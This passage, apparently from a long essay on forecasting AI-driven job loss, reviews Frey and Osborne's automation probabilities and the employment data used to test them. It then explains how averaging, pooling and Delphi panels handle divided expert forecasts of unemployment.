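2. From the 70 labels, it estimates a number *f* for every point, which is high for automatable occupations and low for others. It assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of *f*.
3. It converts *f* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). A value of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −3 gives about 5%.

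An occupation unlike any of the 70 ends up near 50%, because the labels provide little information about it.

Finally, Frey and Osborne added up the workers in all occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more and found that they made up 47% of US employment in 2010. Another 19% of workers were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in occupations below 0.3.

The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7, not the share expected to be automated. It includes every carpenter, because carpenters have a probability of 0.72, but none of the nearly 900,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners, who have 0.69. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the total with slightly different employment data and got 64% with a cutoff of 0.5, 48% with 0.7 and 31% with 0.9.

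Frey and Osborne tested their classifier only against their own labels. They trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. For a randomly chosen pair of occupations, one labeled 1 and the other 0, the classifier gave the first a higher probability about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler linear model. This shows that the workshop's opinions followed a consistent pattern, which the nine ratings capture, but not whether the opinions were right.

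The classifier's scores also differed from some of Frey and Osborne's labels. They had labeled waiters 0, but the classifier gave waiters 0.94 because their ratings resemble those of occupations labeled 1. Surveyors were labeled 1 and scored 0.38. Frey and Osborne welcomed such corrections because they regarded their labels as imperfect measurements. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, cite Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the classifier was right. Eatsa shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but one chain is weak evidence about an entire occupation.

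### Criticism of the labels

Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, trace most of the method's problems to the 70 labels. Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the workshop participants' opinions, so nobody else can repeat the exercise. They also labeled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the tasks O\*NET lists for them include interviewing workers and recommending changes to management. Coelli and Borland's objection rested partly on their expectation that AI would remain unable to interpret information, and language models now do a lot of this. But the participants were judging the equipment of 2013, which could not do so.

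They also object to the assumption that the data the machines need would be available. Someone would still have to collect it, and gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 skilled office and technical occupations that the workshop labeled automatable, 12 have average or above-average O\*NET ratings for "getting information".

The scores also contradict Frey and Osborne's theory that work requiring dexterity would be hard to automate. Across the full list, occupations that need more dexterity have higher probabilities of automation. Roofers, for example, have a probability of 0.90. Coelli and Borland think this happens because jobs that require dexterity tend to require less originality and persuasion, and the classifier learned mostly from those two traits.

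Other researchers got much lower numbers from the same starting point. Economists at the University of Mannheim estimated that 9% of US jobs are at high risk, and the OECD estimated 14% across its member countries. Both groups used a survey in which individual workers report their tasks, reasoning that two people with the same job title may do different work. Osborne and Frey objected that the Mannheim model also uses workers' sex, education and income, so that a female taxi driver with a PhD is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to explain the gap between 14% and their own 47%. Their critics Coelli and Borland partly agree. They attribute most of the gap between 9% and 47% to the survey's grouping of workers into only 39 broad occupations, which blurs the differences between the jobs within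 each group.

The 47%, 14% and 9% estimates all depend on the same 70 labels from one workshop, so their average of about 23% does not combine the views of three independent groups of experts. Researchers have also applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to Australia, Japan, Germany, South Africa and many other countries, and those studies are not independent forecasts either.

### Employment in the occupations at risk

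In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel identified 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation use as examples, including truck drivers, translators, cashiers and loan officers. Together they had about 31 million jobs in 2008, a fifth of the US total. By 2018 their employment had grown by 7.5%, which was close to the 7.8% that the BLS had projected and above the 6.6% growth for all occupations.

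The average conceals large differences:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −41% |
| Reporters and journalists | 0.11 | −28% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | +3% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49% |

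Handel compared ten occupations that only the newer robots and AI were likely to affect with 17 that older computing had already changed. Employment grew by 13.9% in the ten and by 2.7% in the 17. If the new technology had already been destroying jobs on a large scale, the ten should have done badly.

He also calculated that a 47% fall in employment over 20 years would mean a decline of roughly a quarter per decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank that fast. Frey and Osborne never forecast such a fall in total employment, so this calculation is evidence against the popular reading of their 47% figure more than against their paper.

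Coelli and Borland tested the forecast probabilities on 701 occupations. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others. The difference of 3.5 percentage points is small enough to be chance. The pattern is clearer with the exact probabilities than with the 0.7 cutoff for high risk. Employment in an occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 points less than in one with a probability of 0. But the probabilities account for only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

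Economists had long classified work as routine or non-routine and as manual or cognitive, and these categories explained employment growth better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities did. They account for about 8% of the variation. Employment in routine cognitive work, mainly office and sales jobs, grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland took these categories into account, the remaining effect of Frey and Osborne's probabilities was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Frey and Osborne had given high-risk scores to occupations with 81% of routine cognitive jobs, so their list partly restated what economists already expected.

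The evidence supports the theory about dexterity better than it supports the labels, but only partially. Employment grew about six points more slowly in the third of jobs that need the least perception and manipulation than in the middle third. However, it grew no faster in the third that need the most than in the middle third.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a longer but cruder comparison in *Oops*, a commentary published nine years after the original paper. It reports that employment of insurance underwriters, which it lists as the riskiest occupation, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, the safest occupation on the list, fell by 8.9%. However, telemarketers also had a probability of 0.99, and their numbers halved.

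ITIF's more useful figure is a negative correlation of 0.26 between automation risk and "actual job loss". Read literally, this means riskier occupations lost fewer jobs, but the rest of the commentary makes clear that they lost slightly more. The figure makes sense as a correlation of −0.26 between risk and employment growth. It accounts for about 7% of the variation, which is more than Coelli and Borland found but still very little.

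### Whether automation itself cost jobs

All of these tests assume that any automation would reduce the number of jobs. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, checked that assumption with 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. On average, employment and pay in jobs that became more automated did not rise or fall relative to other jobs.

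Scholl and Hanson also found that two published measures of vulnerability to automation helped to predict which jobs were already automated. Together with pay and employment, these measures accounted for about 15% of the variation. But 25 ordinary job features accounted for about 55%, and the vulnerability measures added little to them. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work. The same features predicted automation throughout the 20 years, so Scholl and Hanson found no sign that a new kind of automation had begun.

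The experts' standards may have drifted. Someone who called a job "highly automated" in 1999 may have seen the same level of automation as ordinary by 2019, which would hide a real increase. Hanson acknowledges this problem in *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Most of the period also came before Frey and Osborne's paper, so the study mainly tests whether vulnerability measures fit the past. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to another post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, saying that five more years of data had not changed the results much.

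### The years since 2019

The most recent test covers the pandemic and the arrival of generative AI. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compared employment in 2019 and 2024 for 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones.

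Small occupations can easily skew the averages, which give every occupation equal weight. Dredge operators count as much as customer service representatives. Employment of fashion models, a tiny occupation, grew by 131%. Without them, the other 35 high-risk occupations shrank by about 6% on average, the same as the moderate-risk group. Employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations, 11 of the 18 moderate-risk ones and 8 of the 16 low-risk ones.

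The 70 occupations are not a representative sample, because Broady and colleagues took them from two lists of 40 occupations, one where Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is most useful and one where it is least useful. This leaves out most occupations in the middle. The pandemic also hurt some occupations for reasons unrelated to automation.

| Test | Period | Occupations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholl and Hanson | 1999–2019 | 832 job types | Changes in automation predicted neither pay nor employment |
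| Handel | 2008–2018 | 27 cited as at risk | +7.5%, against +6.6% for all jobs |
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–2018 | 701 | High-risk +7.4%, others +10.9% |
| ITIF | 2013–2021 | Over 600 | Correlation of risk with growth about −0.26 |
| Broady and colleagues | 2019–2024 | 70 | High-risk −3%, moderate −6%, low-risk +8% |

The results conflict on whether the occupations at risk grew or shrank, mostly because the researchers chose different occupations and years. Handel's group of occupations grew faster than average because it includes fast food workers and warehouse laborers, two very large occupations that each grew by more than a quarter. Coelli and Borland's figures cover an economic expansion, while the Chicago Fed's span a pandemic. But in all three tests that use Frey and Osborne's own probabilities, high-risk occupations did worse than low-risk ones.

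The effect is small in every study. Coelli and Borland's estimate of its size is the best, because it covers nearly every occupation and gives larger ones more weight. High-risk occupations had about 48% of jobs in 2013, so a shortfall of 3.5 points comes to about 1.7% of all jobs over five years. If the gap kept growing at that rate for 20 years, it would reach about 7% of all jobs. Even the largest gap within the margin of error, about eight points in five years, would reach only 16% of all jobs over 20 years. This extrapolation is crude and probably exaggerates the effect, because it attributes the whole gap to technology, but the result is still far below 47%.

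### The 2014 Pew–Elon canvass

A second well-known forecast came from a 2014 survey in which the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether AI applications and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. Pew summarized the 48% as expecting robots and digital agents to displace significant numbers of blue- and white-collar workers, but the question was about the net effect on jobs, not displacement alone.

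The US did not have mass unemployment by 2025, and its labor market looked better than when Pew published the results in August 2014. Between then and January 2025, unemployment fell from about 6% to about 4%, the share of adults with jobs rose from 59% to 60%, and employers added roughly 20 million jobs.

It is harder to settle whether the 48% were wrong about the question itself, which was about jobs displaced and created by AI and robots. No official statistic counts either. Total employment would have risen anyway as the population grew and the economy recovered from the 2008 recession, so AI and robots could have had a negative effect that other growth outweighed. The question also didn't name a country or a data source, so its organizers had no agreed way to resolve it.

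The split also gives almost no information as a forecast. Treated as the group's probability, 48% has a Brier score of 0.23 if the answer is no and 0.27 if it is yes, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Nor is 48% really a probability, because the respondents answered yes or no. Someone who thought the chance was 51% and someone who was certain would both have said yes. Collecting probabilities could have shown whether the group was evenly divided between people confident in opposite answers or mostly unsure.

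### What one can fairly score

Frey and Osborne ranked 702 occupations by their probability of computerisation, so it is fair to score the ranking. It did a little better than chance, a modest result for such a detailed list. The older division into routine and non-routine work, which was available before they wrote, did better. A forecaster who used the ranking alone to predict which occupations would shrink would have been right about telemarketers and switchboard operators but wrong about industrial truck operators, who had a probability of 0.93 and grew by 28% between 2019 and 2024.

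Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they listed wages, the cost of equipment, regulation and public resistance among the factors they had left out. They also warned that automating some tasks may only free workers to do others. The employment data show that it is badly wrong to assume every exposed job disappears within a few years, but not how many of these jobs machines could do.

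Frey and Osborne gave a loose timeline of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", so the longer period does not end until the early 2030s. But they also wrote that their probabilities "can be seen as a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations likely to be automated relatively soon. They expected a first wave to replace most workers in transportation and logistics, along with the bulk of office support and production workers. More than a decade later, this looks only partly right. Office work has grown far more slowly than other work, but jobs for truck drivers and for people who move freight by hand grew between 2008 and 2018, the latter by 27%.

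Osborne and Frey denied in a 2018 reply that they had made a prediction. They compared themselves to the economist Herbert Simon, who foresaw in 1960 that computers would take over routine work but did not say when. Routine jobs did decline after 1980. Osborne and Frey also argued that 47% did not look extraordinary beside the changes of the twentieth century, since the share of American workers in agriculture has fallen from over 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now.

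The reply is convincing about the headline but less so about the timeline. A loss of that size would be ordinary economic change over a century but a catastrophe over two decades. Policymakers needed to know which was more likely, and the 2013 paper encouraged readers to expect the faster loss with phrases like "relatively soon". An estimate of technical feasibility without dates can't be wrong in any given year, which also makes it less useful for planning a budget.

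### How generative AI changes the ranking

Generative AI has cast more doubt on Frey and Osborne's ranking than any of the employment data has. They expected creative and social work to be among the last to be automated, and automation to fall mainly on low-wage jobs. Their classifier gave writers and authors a 0.038 probability of automation, and application software developers 0.042. In the text, however, they suggested that software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable.

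Broady and colleagues concluded that machines had improved at all three kinds of ability that Frey and Osborne thought they would struggle with. In one 2025 study they cite, language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56%. In another, people rated jokes from ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes written by humans. Robots have also become better at handling irregular objects and recovering from mistakes.

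Researchers at Microsoft used 200,000 conversations to score occupations by how much of the work people successfully use Copilot for. Copilot is highly applicable to 12 of the 16 low-risk occupations in the Chicago Fed sample, including writers, editors and mathematicians, but almost useless for 21 of the 36 high-risk ones, such as roofers and dishwashers. Part of this contrast comes from choosing occupations at the two extremes. Even so, someone who used the 2013 list today to find the jobs most exposed to chatbots would often pick the wrong ones.

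Frey and Osborne have since revised their view in an essay titled *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accept that language models have weakened the creative and social obstacles to automation, especially for online interactions, but think work that depends on meeting people face to face remains much harder to automate. They also expect AI to help less skilled people produce passable writing, images and code. This would increase competition and lower pay for people who do this work, much as Uber did for taxi drivers, and job counts would not capture that harm.

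Total employment does not yet follow the new pattern of exposure. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by about 4% in the occupations where Copilot is most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it is least applicable. Employment in the first group dipped slightly in 2024, the last year of the data. These totals cover workers of all ages, so they could easily hide a slowdown in hiring young people, like the one in the ADP payroll records.

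## What does averaging do to a divided panel?

Neither the payroll data nor the record of earlier forecasts has settled which camp is right, so anyone who needs a single forecast now has to combine conflicting opinions. The obvious way is to average them, but different kinds of average can give very different estimates of the risk of mass unemployment when a panel is split into two camps.

### One panel, four answers

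Suppose a panel forecasts US unemployment in 2030. Forecasters with 80% of the weight expect 5%, and those with the other 20% expect 15%. Each forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of 1 point for the majority and 3 points for the minority. The majority puts the chance of unemployment above 10% at about one in 3.5 million, while the minority puts it at 95%.

In the formulas below, *w₁*, *w₂* and so on are the forecasters' weights, which add up to 1.

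The median is the value with half of the weight on either side. Whole distributions can be combined by taking the median of the experts' 10th percentiles, then of their 50th percentiles, and so on. Here the majority has more than half of the weight at every percentile, so the result is exactly the majority's forecast. If the minority's weight rose from 49% to 51%, the combined forecast would jump from 5% to 15%.

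Probability averaging, or the linear pool, averages the probabilities that forecasters give to each outcome. If *F₁*(*x*) is the first forecaster's probability of an outcome of *x* or less, then

*F*(*x*) = *w₁F₁*(*x*) + *w₂F₂*(*x*) + …

The chance of unemployment above 10% is 0.8 × 0.0000003 + 0.2 × 0.952, or 19%. The combined distribution has two peaks, one at 5% and one at 15%, with very little probability between them.

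Quantile averaging averages the forecasters' percentiles instead. If *Q₁*(*p*) is the value that the first forecaster thinks the outcome will fall below with probability *p*, then

*Q*(*p*) = *w₁Q₁*(*p*) + *w₂Q₂*(*p*) + …

The two 90th percentiles, for example, are 6.3% and 18.8%, and their weighted average is 8.8%. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that when every forecast is a normal distribution, the combined one is too, and its mean and standard deviation are the weighted averages of the individual ones. The mean here is 7% and the standard deviation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 points. Unemployment of 10% is a little over two standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of exceeding it is 1.6%.

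The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds. If *f₁*(*x*) is the height of the first forecaster's curve at *x*, then

*f*(*x*) = *c* × *f₁*(*x*)^*w₁* × *f₂*(*x*)^*w₂* × …

where *c* is whatever number makes the total probability equal 1. With normal distributions, each forecaster effectively counts in proportion to weight divided by variance, so confident people count for more. The majority gets 0.8/1 = 0.8 and the minority 0.2/9 = 0.022. The combined mean is 5.3%, the standard deviation is 1.1 points, and the chance of unemployment above 10% is about 0.001%.

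| Method | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.0% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 0.00003% |
| Logarithmic pool | 5.3% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Quantile averaging | 7.0% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Probability averaging | 7.0% | 3.8% | 5.3% | 15.0% | 19% |

The choice of formula therefore determines whether a state acts on the minority's warning. Suppose a state could pay $1 million for a credit line that would save it $20 million if unemployment passed 10%. The credit line is worth buying if the chance of that is above 5%, so a state that averaged probabilities would buy it and a state that used any of the other methods would not.

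The 0.001% is so small partly because a normal distribution makes the majority almost certain that unemployment will stay below 10%. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the majority gave unemployment above 10% a 1% chance, the average would be 0.8 × (−4.60) + 0.2 × 2.99 = −3.08, which converts to a probability of 4.4%. The linear pool would barely change, rising from 19% to 20%. If even one forecaster gives an event a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool's combined probability is also zero, however small that forecaster's weight.

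### How much this matters in a real survey

The headline figures from Karger and colleagues are medians, calculated separately for each percentile. To show disagreement, they also averaged the economists' probabilities. For participation in 2030, the two methods give nearly the same range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, 57.3% to 65.0% with medians and 56.9% to 65.2% with averaged probabilities. For forecasts that assume rapid AI progress, the range is about 50% wider with averaged probabilities (53.1% to 64.4%) than with medians (54.7% to 62.3%).

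The median hides much more disagreement among the superforecasters. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress is 54.6%. But the median is 30% among the 10 who expect such progress to raise annual GDP growth to at least 5% by 2030, and 59% among the 22 who expect slower growth. With today's adult population, the gap is about 78 million people. Ten people are a small group, but half of them gave answers between 25% and 36%, so the low figure is not due to a single outlier.

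### Error or different futures

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give a rule for choosing an averaging method when nobody can check the forecasts in time. They study epidemics, where planners often need projections for scenarios that may never happen. They recommend probability averaging if each forecast describes a different possible future, and quantile averaging if the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same thing.

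If three economists use the same model and get 4.8%, 5.0% and 5.3%, the differences are probably estimation error, and it makes sense to average them away. The two-camp panel is different, as its variance shows. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means:

- average variance: 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 3² = 2.6
- variance of the means: 0.8 × (5 − 7)² + 0.2 × (15 − 7)² = 16

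Disagreement between the camps makes up 86% of the total variance of 18.6. Quantile averaging discards that disagreement, so its variance is only about 2 (a standard deviation of 1.4). It also moves probability to outcomes that neither camp considers likely. It gives a 34% chance that unemployment will be between 7.5% and 10%, although the majority gives that range 0.6% and the minority 4%.

By this rule, probability averaging is better suited to the dispute between the high-displacement and low-displacement camps, because they expect different things to happen to the economy. Their forecasts of 15% and 5% are not two noisy measurements of a single value such as 7%.

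### Which average has been more accurate

Tests on real forecasts do not all favor the same method. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler proved that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. They then tested both on GDP growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better whether the averaged probabilities were too confident or not confident enough. Karger and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that their percentile-by-percentile method may be more accurate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, describes a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases.

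The evidence against quantile averaging comes from panels of specialists. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* applies the method to 49 studies in which experts answered questions whose answers could be checked. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the combined forecasts were accurate, compared with 3 when experts were weighted by their tested accuracy. The combined ranges were typically narrow and too often missed the truth, which is a serious weakness for anyone worried about extreme outcomes. A panel on AI is probably more like these panels than like the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Professional forecasters of next year's inflation mostly use the same data and similar models, so much of their disagreement may well be noise.

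Probability averaging tends to err in the other direction. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any weighted average of different forecasts that are each calibrated is uncalibrated. An example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) helps show why. Two experts are forecasting whether a coin will land heads. The coin may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Each expert has seen one earlier toss, which came up heads, and correctly gives heads a two-thirds chance. If they saw the same toss, two-thirds is also the right combined forecast. If they saw different tosses, heads will come up three-quarters of the time, because two heads are stronger evidence than one, but the average of their forecasts is still two-thirds.

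A linear pool's distribution is usually too wide for the same reason, but the extra width can help if the individual forecasters are overconfident, as people often are. *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in disease forecasting. In forecasts of the next few weeks, where individual models do fairly well, the linear pool's ranges tend to be too wide. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best. The paper concludes that no method is best everywhere. A forecast of employment in 2030 or 2050 is more like the long-term projections, which is a modest argument for the linear pool.

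Trimming, which leaves out the most extreme forecasts, can also remove a minority view. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* describes a version that drops the highest and lowest probability at each value and averages the rest. In a panel of ten with two members in the high-unemployment camp, this leaves one of them and cuts the chance of unemployment above 10% from 19% to 12%. In a panel of five with one such member, it removes the only dissenter, and the chance falls to almost zero. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. This could perform well on average, but it would still move some of the probability into the gap between the camps.

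### Pushing an average away from 50%

The coin example suggests that when forecasters have different evidence, their average is too cautious, and moving it closer to 0 or 1 should help. Forecasting researchers call this correction extremizing. Random errors are a second reason to extremize. Someone who should say 2% can be wrong by at most two percentage points downward but by far more upward, so random errors push the average of many such answers toward 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) made the general case for extremizing.

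Log-odds show how far to push. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster's log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the strength of that forecaster's evidence. The logarithmic pool averages the strengths, when adding them would often be more sensible. For the coin:

- starting log-odds: ln(0.5/0.5) = 0
- each expert: ln(0.667/0.333) = 0.69
- correct combined forecast: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

The right adjustment multiplies the average log odds by about 1.6. Adding the two forecasts' log odds would give 1.39, or 80%, which is too high because both tosses are only evidence about the same unknown bias. Neyman cites a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, who found that multiplying by 2 worked well on real forecasts.

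Extremizing goes wrong if it pushes the average forecast away from the wrong starting point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the correction should raise the 30%, but a rule that pushes away from 50% would lower it. The starting point matters a great deal for rare events such as very high unemployment. Doubling the distance in log-odds between the linear pool's 19% and a starting point of 50% gives 5%. If unemployment above 10% normally has a 2% chance, doubling the distance from 2% instead gives 73%.

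Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because the two-camp panel breaks the assumption behind extremizing, which is that people hold separate pieces of evidence and interpret them correctly. Forecasters of AI's effect on jobs have largely read the same papers and drawn opposite conclusions from them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters differ only in the information they have, though even then it may not help.

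### Why simple averages are hard to beat

In 1993, Winkler and Poses concluded that simple averages seemed to do at least as well as more complicated methods, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes. Howerton and colleagues also found equal weights surprisingly robust across many fields. More complicated methods must estimate their weights from past performance, and when the record is short, luck strongly affects the estimates.

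*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, explains that averages also have a built-in advantage. Suppose one person forecasts unemployment of 5% and another forecasts 15%.

- If the outcome is 9%, they are wrong by 4 and 6 points, or 5 on average. The average forecast, 10%, is wrong by only 1.
- If the outcome is 4%, they are wrong by 1 and 11 points, or 6 on average. The average forecast is also wrong by 6.

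Averaging two forecasts partly cancels their errors when the outcome falls between them. Otherwise, the average does as well as the typical forecaster. It can't do worse than that, but it can do much worse than the better of the two.

This advantage is smaller for a panel with two opposing theories. If one camp is exactly right and unemployment is either 5% or 15%, the 10% average is wrong by five points in either case, which is no better on average than picking a forecaster at random. The argument also concerns single-number forecasts. According to the same review, diversity helps an average of single numbers but can make an average of probabilities worse.

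### Weighting by scenario

Averaging can also combine scenarios. One can multiply the economists' forecast for each AI scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey by the scenario's probability and add the results. For participation in 2050, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in that order:

0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 = 57.6%

However, the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58.3% when they did not assume any scenario. The 0.7-point gap would be about two million people in today's population.

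It is tempting to conclude that the economists contradicted themselves, but a gap like this can appear when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Consider three forecasters and two scenarios:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Participation if rapid | Participation otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 60% | 59.0% |
| B | 10% | 58% | 60% | 59.8% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 56% | 51.8% |

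The average chance of rapid progress is 30%, and the median forecasts are 50% with rapid progress and 60% without it. Weighting these forecasts by their probabilities gives 57%, but the median of the overall forecasts is 59%. The two-point gap arises only because medians don't combine the way averages do. The weighted calculation also treats each economist's median as a mean, which is wrong if the economist sees more risk on one side. Karger and colleagues make the same assumption when they check individual answers for consistency.

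Their check on this point was also very loose. According to their appendix, they flagged an answer only if the gap was more than five times the direct forecast, which is impossible for a participation rate of 58%, though this may be a misprint. They also excluded people whose direct forecast fell outside the range of their own three scenario forecasts and who did not revise it, but that allows large inconsistencies within the range.

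The gap could still reflect something real. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. They might do so more when forecasting directly than when asked to imagine rapid AI progress. The 2050 unemployment forecasts fit this idea, since the scenarios imply 5.6% and the direct median is 5.0%. However, most of these answers look like round numbers. Only the individual responses could show whether people contradicted themselves.

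Scenario weighting is most useful for finding out how much beliefs about AI affect the combined forecast, because one can keep the economists' forecasts for each scenario and replace their probabilities with someone else's. In the February 2026 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, economists' median probabilities were 25% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid. Scaled up to total 100%, these probabilities lower the forecast for participation from 57.6% to 57.2%. Even a 100% probability of rapid progress lowers it only to 55%. Changing the scenario probabilities can't add the risk of mass job loss to the combined forecast, so someone who wants to include that risk would have to add people who expect mass job loss within a scenario.

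### One forecast or two

Some disagreements may be too deep to average. If the two camps' views on new tasks and demand amount to incompatible models of the economy, a mean unemployment forecast of 7% describes an outcome that neither camp expects. It is also a poor basis for planning, because a benefit fund sized for 7% would be larger than necessary if one camp is right and far too small if the other is.

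The weights are also hard to defend. In the two-camp example, the chance of unemployment above 10% is almost exactly 95% of the minority's weight, so it would be 9.5% if that weight were 10% and 29% if it were 30%. In a survey, the weight usually depends on who was invited and who replied. Leaving out the most alarmed people, as Karger and colleagues' survey mostly did, gives them a weight near zero even though nobody has decided they are wrong. Publishing the forecasts separately avoids presenting the result of such an accident as a measured probability. Korinek and colleagues did this with their three scenarios for 2030, which they published without probabilities.

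The argument for combining forecasts is that any decision implies a weight, even if no one states it. A state that declines the $1 million credit line is acting as if the chance of very high unemployment were below 5%. A linear pool can also combine forecasts based on incompatible theories. Shandross and colleagues describe each forecast as an alternative account of the future, weighted by the probability that it is the true one. Similarly, a doctor who is unsure which of two diseases a patient has can give each a probability without imagining a patient with an average of the two. The objection to the 7% applies to summarizing a two-peaked distribution by its mean, not to combining the forecasts.

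Combining therefore seems reasonable for decisions, as long as the method is probability averaging and the separate forecasts and their weights appear beside the result, so that readers can change the weights. The credit line is worth buying if the minority's weight is at least about 5.3%, because 0.053 × 0.952 is just over 0.05. Two officials who set that weight at 10% and 40% would both buy it, even though they disagree about the forecast.

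## What does a Delphi panel do to disagreement?

Experts on a Delphi panel learn what the others think and can revise their own views before the forecasts are averaged. This usually reduces disagreement, but it is harder to tell whether the experts have learned something or only given way to the majority. In one of the earliest Delphi studies, the panel expected automation to displace a quarter of the workforce by about 1975.

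### How the rounds work

Researchers at RAND, a California institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, devised the method in the late 1940s. They distrusted round-table discussions, where the most senior or loudest person can sway the rest and people hate to abandon a view they have stated in public. Olaf Helmer, who helped to develop the method, set out the usual procedure in *Analysis of the Future* (1967):

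1. Each expert answers the questions alone and in writing.
2. The organizers send everyone the median answer and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. The experts answer again, and anyone whose new answer lies outside that range has to give a reason.
3. The organizers circulate a short summary of these reasons. The experts revise their answers once more, and those who are still outside the range explain why the opposing arguments did not persuade them.
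4. The organizers circulate these criticisms too, and everyone gives a final answer. The median of the final answers becomes the group's forecast.

Experts on a Delphi panel don't know who gave which answer. RAND's early panels had four or five rounds. The organizers have to choose when to stop. If they stop as soon as the experts agree, they will tend to report agreement, but if they stop when the answers no longer change between rounds, the panel can finish still split into two camps.

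The Delphi procedure demands more of people who disagree with the majority, because only they have to defend their answers. Helmer noticed that people without strong convictions moved toward the median, while those who thought they had a good argument mostly kept their original estimate.

This kind of movement can make a forecast look more precise without making it more accurate. If every expert moves exactly halfway toward the median, the interquartile range halves, but the median stays the same because nobody has crossed it. The median can improve only if some experts cross it, which they are most likely to do when they learn a new fact or hear an argument they had not considered.

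### The 1964 forecast of office automation

Gordon and Helmer (1964) made the first large attempt at long-range forecasting with the method, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of these were RAND staff or consultants, and the others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered subjects from space travel to the prevention of war, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

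The panel on automation began by listing developments it thought possible. One was the automation of office work and services "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force". Each panelist then spread 100 points of probability over a series of future periods, and Gordon and Helmer used the answers to work out the year by which that person thought the event had an even chance of having happened. The median year was about 1975.

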